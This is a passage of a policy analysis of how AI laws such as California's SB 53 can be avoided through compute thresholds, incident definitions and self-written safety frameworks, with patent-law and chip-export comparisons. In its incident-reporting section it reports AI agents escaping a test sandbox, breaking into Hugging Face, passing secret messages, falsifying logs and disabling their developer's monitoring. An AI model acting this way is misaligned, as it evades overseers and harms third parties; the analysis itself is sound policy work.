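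Restructuring might also take a developer outside SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, at least on paper. The law adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but its compute-based definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates. If one subsidiary trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continued the training with 5 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model, but neither subsidiary would have used 10^26. A court could well find that the parent company had "initiated the training" and intended to use the full amount. This is a prediction from the law's wording, and no company is known to have tried such a restructuring.

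### Anthropic's disclosure

A compute threshold can fail even when nobody relabels or restructures a system. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

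Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some powerful models, and that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

McCandlish confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Leaving out later training therefore does not explain why the models fell below the line. The same post quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. For those models, the accounting choices discussed above would probably not change the result.

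Anthropic may still be covered by the state laws. The disclosure concerned only most of its models, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that its strongest, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and because its revenue is far above $500 million, it would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks however little compute its other models used. But SB 53 requires a report on release only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold. It publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a less willing company could stop. A company that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53.

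Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. Compute is one of its largest costs, so it would want to save compute even without a threshold. It has also been asking for a lower threshold, which would cover more of its own models. Yet the result meets all of Yew and colleagues' criteria for avoision, since it keeps to the letter of the law but runs against the aim of covering models at the frontier. Their criteria do not include a company's motive, so they cannot separate avoision from ordinary engineering. The motive may matter little to a regulator, since the model is outside the law either way, but it matters more for the remedy. A rule against artificial arrangements would have no effect here, because a more efficient training method is a real technical improvement.

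When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 compute threshold but much lighter duties. The text of SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. It does not mention that frontier models could themselves fall below the threshold.

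More efficient training could weaken any fixed compute threshold. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A capability that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the start would take 4 × 10^25 after one year, 1.3 × 10^25 after two and 4.4 × 10^24 after three. A developer could match the original model with too little compute to meet the American definition after one year, or to trigger the EU's presumption after three.

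Beyond state law, several proposed international agreements on AI would require monitoring of large clusters of chips, on the assumption that nobody could train a dangerous model without one. BackslashN thought the disclosure looked like "really bad news" for these plans. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic still needs enormous computing capacity for its research, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in the field. But the disclosure weakens the assumption that a small final training run means a weak model.

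Kaplan's article was mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. A more efficient training method would lower the loss, so a limit based on loss would reflect improvements that an operation count misses. But pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its model much more capable after pretraining without changing the loss.

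### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers, as IT之家 reports. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic can't see their figures but believes it trains more efficiently, which would mean that more of its models fall between the two thresholds.

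On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the threshold would burden smaller companies and independent developers with rules meant for much more advanced systems, and would give an advantage to large companies, which could absorb the cost more easily. He estimated the compute in leading models at around 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed threshold.

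Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened part of this argument. Some models that used less than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier, and these were at most ten times above the proposed threshold. The gap may still be a hundredfold for other companies, but a threshold based on the developer that uses the most compute would miss models from the most efficient developer.

Sacks's point about cost is stronger, because writing a safety framework or hiring an evaluator costs about the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. How many small developers would have to pay depends on the rest of the definition. At the rental price used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which most independent developers can't afford but a start-up could after one good funding round. A model with 100 billion active parameters would cross the threshold after training on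 about 17 trillion tokens. If the law kept its own-compute test, most companies that fine-tune existing models would remain outside the definition.

A revenue condition would protect small developers further, and Anthropic's proposal is aimed at large ones. If California lowered its threshold but kept the $500 million revenue test, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report with each new frontier model but would not need the full framework. But Sacks was responding to a call for a federal law, and Congress might not include the same condition. Smaller developers that sell in Europe already face the EU's presumption, which has a 10^25 threshold and no revenue condition.

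California may move first. The Department of Technology's recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, but the department cannot change the threshold itself. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation. The final law leaves that decision to the legislature. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report in November that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards could make the threshold less important, but they would give Sacks's objection more force.

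The legislature would have to lower the threshold often. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its level every year, cutting the threshold to a tenth would make up for about two years of progress. If it fell to a sixth every year, the same cut would make up for about fifteen months. New York's RAISE Act will have taken longer than that to take effect, more than eighteen months from the legislature's vote in June 2025.

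## California's incident-reporting rule and companies' own risk categories

SB 53 covers AI models above a compute threshold, but a developer must report an accident involving one of them only if it is a "critical safety incident". The developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer is the first to judge whether an accident fits the definition, much as a vendor of hiring software is the first to judge whether its product is high-risk under the EU AI Act.

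### The definition and the Hugging Face intrusion

Two of the definition's four clauses refer to "catastrophic risk". In the text of SB 53 reproduced by Emerging Technology Observatory, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

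In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The table applies each clause to the intrusion.

| What the clause requires | Did the intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) that results in death or injury | No |
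| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but there were no reported injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

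Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could contribute to the $1 billion threshold, but five datasets would fall far short of it. An agent could probably do $900 million of damage to a bank without meeting any of the first three clauses, as long as nobody died or was injured.

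Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

These explanations are convincing for the first three clauses. The fourth is harder to dismiss because it does not require injury or damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. METR published this in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about it.

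KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, which is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. A better argument for OpenAI is that the deception did not show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, since the agents were only trying to do well on a test and did limited damage. However, agents that can break into one company while concealing their activity might do much more damage to another, and the law does not define how large an increase must be to count as material.

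Excluding some tests makes sense because developers often test whether a model will deceive them, and without an exception they might have to report their own successful safety tests. But the exception depends on what the developer designed the test to do, so a company could describe a hacking test as a general test for bad behaviour and claim that it covered deception too. No company is known to have tried this.

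The intrusion exposed a gap in the definition, but it does not prove recharacterisation, because OpenAI didn't redescribe the event to avoid a report. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI itself announced the intrusion on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

### Did the compute threshold matter too?

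Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has suggested that the compute threshold also excluded the incident from the reporting requirement. This is possible, because SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models but only encourages them to report those involving models below the threshold.

KQED reports that the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If any of the models responsible had used more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would not have excluded the incident. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated that some recent OpenAI models exceeded that figure. This is weak evidence about later models, especially since Kaplan's disclosure showed that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

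OpenAI seems to consider itself a frontier developer. In February 2026 it said it was complying with SB 53, and after the intrusion it asked California to extend the law's protections to "frontier models" in training. But neither statement shows how much compute the models in the July test had used. McCandlish's suggestion is therefore unconfirmed, and it isn't needed to explain the state's position. The harm clauses would have excluded the intrusion even if every model involved had used 10^27 operations, and the state's comments were about the kind of incident, not the size of the models.

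### Attempts to close the gap

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Governor Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

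The proposed definition would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because it requires no death, injury or minimum amount of damage. But it might not cover agents taking over a public website if they reached no confidential information. Mission Local mentions a report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. The definition would also exclude an agent switching off OpenAI's own monitoring, because OpenAI is not a third party. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed this kind of behaviour in October. OpenAI's separate request for stronger cybersecurity might help prevent such incidents, but it would not bring them under the definition.

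SB 53 already covers models in internal use to some extent. A large frontier developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Unlike incident reports, these summaries cover what the developer thinks could go wrong rather than events that have happened.

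A wider definition might still not inform the public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year, starting in January 2027. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents, which would go further than a confidential report to the state.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a suspicion that the amendments would also slow OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller company might find such costs harder to absorb. The concern is reasonable for rivals that train frontier models, but not for companies that only build on those models.

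The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature seems not to have changed the incident definition. It did pass two related bills, which Governor Newsom signed. He describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed.

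State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July intrusion. He was then running for Congress partly on his record on AI safety, so he had an interest in saying so.

The November report that followed Newsom's order recommends expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

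### California's lawsuit

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November without waiting for an amendment. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance law. Xinhua's account of the legal claims does not mention SB 53, although that law has its own rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

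Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

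Neither legal claim requires a model to have used 10^26 operations or an accident to have injured anyone. The claims are therefore harder to avoid by choosing the right description, but their outcomes are also harder to predict. Bonta will have to persuade a court that OpenAI's testing interfered with a right shared by the public, even though the agents' best-known victim was a single company.

The possible penalties are also hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. Each violation of the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer instead, the total could be far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and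 change how it operates, which could matter more than the penalties.

### When "frontier" and "experimental" were only labels

Developers chose their own categories for safety purposes well before SB 53. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental, that it wanted feedback, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a model card about three weeks after the release. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

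Critics objected that both companies had promised to be open about safety. But those promises were voluntary, so the labels did not take the models outside any law. OpenAI's label also had some basis, because the company released a more capable model, o3, two days later.

OpenAI could not rely on the same explanation under SB 53, because a model above the compute threshold is a frontier model even if its developer has a better one. Google's explanation comes closer to an exception in the law. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" excludes giving the model to someone else "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A company could say that the main purpose of an experimental release was to collect feedback. This would be plausible if it gave the model to fifty outside testers, but not if it let millions of people use the model for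 their own work.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but the law leaves the content largely to the company. The California State Assembly analysis says that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. Whether a company's conduct complies with the law therefore depends on how the company worded its framework.

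The first prominent dispute over such wording began in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to get this rating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires special safeguards for models with this rating, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

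OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework. In the safety report released with the model, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safety report to clarify it.

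The dispute therefore raises the questions of what the framework requires and what the model can do. If the safeguards were missing, as the Midas Project alleges, each combination of answers leads to the following result.

| What triggers the safeguards | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk alone | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |
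| High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy | OpenAI followed its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |

OpenAI has to be right on both questions, and its evidence on the second is limited. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to want more than an internal assessment, although it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy meant in OpenAI's framework.

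Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge might treat a safety framework the same way. The judge might instead be reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a rule it never meant to adopt.

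SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The statute makes no such exception to the duty to comply with the framework. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its own reading, it could therefore avoid liability for saying that it had complied and still have violated that duty.

The Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but in February would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute doesn't seem to have clarified the law by the summer. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for privacy, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

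The dispute looks more like relabelling than the Hugging Face case does, because OpenAI's reading could excuse it from adding safeguards without any change to the model. But it is not a documented case of avoidance, since OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule from the start and worded it badly. Internal drafts of the framework might show whether it did.

### Should companies write their own rules?

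According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the reasoning behind SB 53 is that companies should be trusted to design their own practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, but government should be able to check their claims. A company can revise its framework as soon as it discovers a new danger, while the legislature may take a year or more to revise a statute. SB 53 also gave legal force to commitments that had been voluntary.

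However, a company takes on more legal risk if its commitments are precise. Suppose one company promises in its framework to restrict every model that solves at least 60% of a set of hacking problems, and another promises "appropriate safeguards where warranted". If both release an unrestricted model that solves 65%, the first has clearly broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The second can argue that it did not think safeguards were warranted. A lawyer who wanted to protect the first company would advise it to copy the second's wording. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail frameworks should have as a question California still has to settle.

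A company can also weaken a precise commitment. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law does not clearly require the developer to publish before it releases a model under the revised framework. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. These changes show that companies rewrite important commitments, though the companies may have had good reasons and nothing shows that SB 53 caused the changes.

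The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thinks a violation is "especially embarrassing" because a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary. OpenAI could have put the autonomy condition in its framework before the release and published a justification. The Midas Project would then have had much less basis for a complaint under the law, even though the model and its safeguards would have been the same.

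California's November report recommends baseline standards that would stop a company from lowering its own minimum, but the state would then have to define high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy. OpenAI could not measure long-range autonomy directly in its own model, and a state agency would probably find it no easier.

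## How far the patent record carries over to AI law

OpenAI clarified its safety framework only when it released the model in dispute. A patent owner has less freedom to clarify wording later, because the patent office keeps a public record of how the applicant obtained the patent, and competitors can use that record in court. AI companies have much the same reasons as patent applicants to choose their words carefully, but they often give up less by doing so.

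### Getting in and staying out

In both fields, much depends on whether something falls into one category, and the party with the most to gain writes the description. Professional advisers in both fields also study each new ruling or guideline. British patent lawyers published drafting strategies within days of new guidance, and lists of functions that may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category could similarly help a vendor of hiring software describe its product.

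AI companies will probably learn more slowly from rulings than patent drafters do. Patent drafters can study millions of office actions, including many in which an examiner rejected a particular wording, while vendors of hiring software have no comparable supply of decisions. But vendors can learn a lot before the first ruling, because the European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of systems that do and don't qualify for each exemption.

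Patent applicants want to get into a legal category, and they have to satisfy an examiner to do so. Most AI companies want to stay out of one, and a vendor that decides its program is not high-risk can start selling it without persuading anyone.

Patents also face opposition after they are granted. A company sued for infringement has a strong reason to attack the patent, so valuable patents tend to get more scrutiny. A vendor's rival has less reason to spend money proving that the vendor's program is high-risk, and may know little about how it works. The vendor's customers may have more reason to object, because a narrow statement of purpose can shift legal duties to them. Yew and colleagues describe a similar dispute under European data protection law, in which Microsoft deflected responsibility for telling students about their data by arguing that the school controlled it.

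A patent claim defines the legal right, so rewriting it changes what the patent owner owns. But a vendor can rewrite the brochure for a hiring program without changing how the program ranks applicants. This makes relabelling more worrying in AI law, but it also means an inspector can test the program itself. AI companies can also make small technical changes. Yew and colleagues predict that some customers will adapt a model with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, because this makes it easier to argue that they have not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

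### What an applicant gives up

A narrower patent claim stops fewer competitors, and an applicant who narrows a claim during examination may be unable to regain the broader coverage later. Festo Corporation faced this problem with two patents on a magnetic cylinder for moving objects. An examiner rejected the first application partly because it did not explain clearly how the device worked. Festo amended the claims to require a pair of one-way sealing rings and a sleeve made of magnetisable material. It also added the sealing rings to the second patent during a later re-examination.

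A competitor, SMC, then sold a similar cylinder with one two-way ring and a sleeve that could not be magnetised. This product fell outside the wording of Festo's claims, so Festo relied on the doctrine of equivalents, which extends a patent to insubstantial substitutes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Festo Corporation v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co., Ltd* (2002) set out how an earlier amendment limits this argument:

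1. Any amendment that narrows a claim to meet a requirement of patent law can bind the owner, even if the requirement concerns only how the application describes the invention.
2. Courts presume that the owner gave up everything between the old wording and the new.
3. The owner can rebut this by showing that a skilled person could not reasonably have been expected to write a claim that covered the substitute. The substitute may have been unforeseeable, for example, or the reason for the amendment may have had little to do with it.

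Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that the doctrine of equivalents exists because words cannot capture every form of an invention. A patent owner who first claimed something broader clearly had the words for it and chose narrower ones. The Federal Circuit had barred every equivalent of an amended feature, but the Supreme Court thought this too strict because the amended wording is also imperfect. It sent the case back and remarked that SMC "may well prevail".

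The same rule would apply to the shop with the pricing formula. Suppose the patent office rejected its claim to a system that sends prices to electronic labels, and the shop then narrowed the claim to labels updated by radio. If a rival used infrared labels, a court would presume that the shop had given up any claim to them, unless nobody could have foreseen such labels when the shop narrowed its claim.

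This constraint has limits. Kennedy noted that a "truly cosmetic" amendment does not narrow the claim, so it does not bind the owner. A drafter who already knows which wording examiners accept can also put it in the original application, leaving no amendment for a competitor to cite. Applicants who filed after *Alice* could do this. Their claims might still be narrow, but the record would not contain an abandoned broader version.

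### Counting clicks

A patent owner must also give a claim the same meaning when suing a competitor as when defending the patent's validity. Amazon's patent covered ordering an item online with "only a single action", such as a mouse click, once the shop had the customer's details. Barnes & Noble's online shop had a similar feature, Express Lane. A shopper clicked on a book in a list to open its page, then clicked a button there to buy it. The order took two clicks from the list but only one from the book's page.

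In *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc* (Pechman, 1999), the trial judge counted the steps in Barnes & Noble's Express Lane from the book's page and found that it probably infringed. But when Barnes & Noble cited an older shopping program, Web Basket, she counted its steps from the first display of the item and found that it did not have single-action ordering. The Federal Circuit's ruling on appeal, *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc* (Clevenger, 2001), called this inconsistent, because Express Lane also took at least two clicks when counted from the first display.

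An older CompuServe service caused Amazon more trouble. Its customers could open a screen, type in a stock symbol and click once to buy a chart for 50 cents. Amazon argued that opening the screen counted as an extra action. But then opening a book's page also counted, and Barnes & Noble's Express Lane would not infringe. The appeal court lifted the order against Barnes & Noble because the older systems raised substantial doubts about the patent's validity, but it left the final decision on validity for a trial. Judge Clevenger quoted an old warning that nobody may twist a patent like a "nose of wax" to suit each argument.

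Amazon had also proposed counting clicks only after the shopper decided to buy, but Judge Clevenger refused to let a claim's meaning depend on someone's state of mind. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, since whether it applies can depend on how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

### What could restrain AI companies?

In AI law, a company's statements to customers and investors could partly replace the public file used in patent law. Pechman noted that Barnes & Noble had called Express Lane a one-click system throughout its website, in its prospectus and in a report to shareholders. Until Amazon sued, the company had apparently never said that ordering took more than one action. The appeal court also thought infringement likely, but it based that view on the wording of the claims. The marketing was useful evidence, but it did not decide what the patent meant.

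Uber's 2016 road tests in California are a clearer, documented case of relabelling, because the company described the same cars differently to the public and to the regulator. It called them "self-driving" but argued that the state's testing rules for automated vehicles did not apply, because a person had to monitor the cars and so they did not fit the legal definition. Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016) called this argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Its author had pointed out the drafting problem when Nevada was writing the rules on which California later modelled its law. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Uber was breaking the law and revoked the cars' registrations that year.

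Yew and colleagues predict something similar under the AI Act and call it "reverse AI-washing". Ordinary AI-washing means marketing a product as AI when it relies on human labour or fixed rules. In the reverse case, a company tries to escape the Act by presenting an AI system as traditional software, perhaps after adding a layer of such software. A vendor could try both at once by promising investors advanced AI and telling an authority that its program only follows rules.

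Treating every advertisement as accurate would misclassify a simple keyword filter as an AI system whenever a salesperson called it "AI-powered". Under a compromise based on *Festo*, an authority would presume that a product does what the company told customers and investors, and the company could rebut this by showing how the product works. This burden seems fair because the company wrote the advertisement and has the code.

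Sometimes it is better to bring a case to stop misleading advertising than to classify a system as advertised. Smith, in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, finds a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly refers only to systems whose users need not pay attention to the road. Tesla has used the term to sell a system whose drivers must pay attention. Classifying those cars as fully autonomous because of the marketing could reinforce the misunderstanding.

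The restraint also depends on whether the audience cares about the description. The hiring vendor discussed earlier has €8 million in annual revenue and might spend 4% of that on initial compliance. If a quarter of its revenue comes from recruiters who found it through advertisements, giving up those advertisements could cost far more than complying. But if recruiters already know what the program does, the vendor can remove the word "ranking" from its brochure and lose few sales.

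| Description | Can outsiders usually see it? | What does the company lose by narrowing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in a published patent application | Yes | Protection against some competitors |
| Purpose of a hiring program under the AI Act | Partly, through marketing | Possibly some sales |
| Weight of a score under New York City's law | No | Very little |
| Training compute of an AI model | No | Nothing, if only the accounting changes |
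| Accident that a developer decides not to report in California | No | Nothing |

Customers may pay more for a capable model, but they rarely care how many operations went into training it. A developer can therefore advertise the model's abilities honestly and still count its compute in a favourable way. Keeping the count accurate would require some other check.

### Can anyone define AI?

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that there may be no right legal definition of a robot or AI. The technologies are too varied and change too quickly, so even a careful definition may be too broad, too narrow or soon irrelevant. Their examples include a California law on social media bots whose definition could cover a person using a smartphone. They also note that federal vehicle safety standards assume a human driver, which could exclude automated cars that drive better than people.

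They propose several alternatives:

- Laws should regulate behaviour where possible, or "verbs, not nouns".
- When a law must distinguish robots from other things, courts should decide case by case, using six functional criteria. Casey and Lemley call this approach "Turing's Razor", after the computer scientist Alan Turing.
- If a definition is unavoidable, regulators should write it instead of legislators, and it should be temporary.

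Between 2021 and 2025, a complaint that the EU's definition of AI was too broad gave way to a concern that it might be too narrow. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany complained that the original proposal covered "almost all existing and future software", because its list of AI techniques included statistical approaches and search methods. The final Act used a different definition, and vendors can use the Commission's 2025 guidelines to argue that some logistic regressions fall outside it.

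*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) draws a more limited conclusion from the same difficulty. It distinguishes the term that sets a law's scope from the definition of that term, and argues that policymakers who lack a good definition of "AI" should use another term to set the scope. For example, legislators could define a program that scores job applicants without settling what intelligence is.

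This is a good reply to the broadest version of Casey and Lemley's argument, but narrower terms can fail too. A threshold of 10^26 operations avoids the question of what AI is, but some leading models already fall below it because they were trained more efficiently. Casey and Lemley's preference for verbs has a similar limit. New York City's law regulates how employers use a score, but employers can still escape it by changing how much weight they give that score.

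Courts have already tried something close to case-by-case judgement on abstract ideas in patent law, and drafters still struggle to predict the rulings on doubtful claims. This approach would probably work less well in AI law, because courts can refine a standard only when somebody brings them cases. Patent cases reach the courts when applicants appeal rejections or competitors challenge patents, but a court has nothing to review if a company quietly decides that its own system is outside the law.

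Letting regulators revise a definition is more promising, especially for numerical thresholds that go out of date quickly. But the American patent office's 2019 guidance is a warning that regulators can also use this power to weaken a definition. The companies most affected will have a strong interest in how regulators use it.

### Patent lessons that still apply

The best lesson to carry over is that drafters learn what to write from published examples. An authority should therefore expect more products to resemble the exempt examples, and should check whether the products changed or only their descriptions did. Guidance should not be kept secret for this reason, since honest companies need it too.

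For a reworded patent claim, the useful question was what a competitor may still do; in AI law, it is what has changed for the person affected. If a vendor now calls its ranking "file organisation" but Ana is still number 200 in a list of which recruiters read only the top 40, nothing has changed for her. If the vendor removes the ordering and recruiters read her application, the change is real, even if the vendor made it only to avoid the Act.

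Europe's easy hardware test followed by a stricter examination is less transferable, because no examiner makes an AI vendor take the second step.

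## Ways of writing the definition and how each holds up

Legislators who cannot count on an examiner can still base a definition on a number, a product's purpose, the size of the company or an official's decision. They can also let an authority disregard artificial arrangements, or have outsiders check a company's answers.

A good definition is hard to escape by relabelling, restructuring or trivial redesign. It also lets companies tell in advance whether it covers them, and it does not cover harmless products. These aims conflict, as in the US rules on exporting AI chips.

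### Fixed numbers and Nvidia's chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US controls on commercial exports, began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. It set limits on processing power and transmission bandwidth, as DIGITIMES describes, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both.

The first limit was 4,800 on a scale that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 reached exactly. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

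About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data link slowed to 400 GB/s. It then made the H800 by likewise slowing the link on its faster H100. Both were real redesigns, but the buyers lost little. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that selling them was legal, and that BIS believed such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

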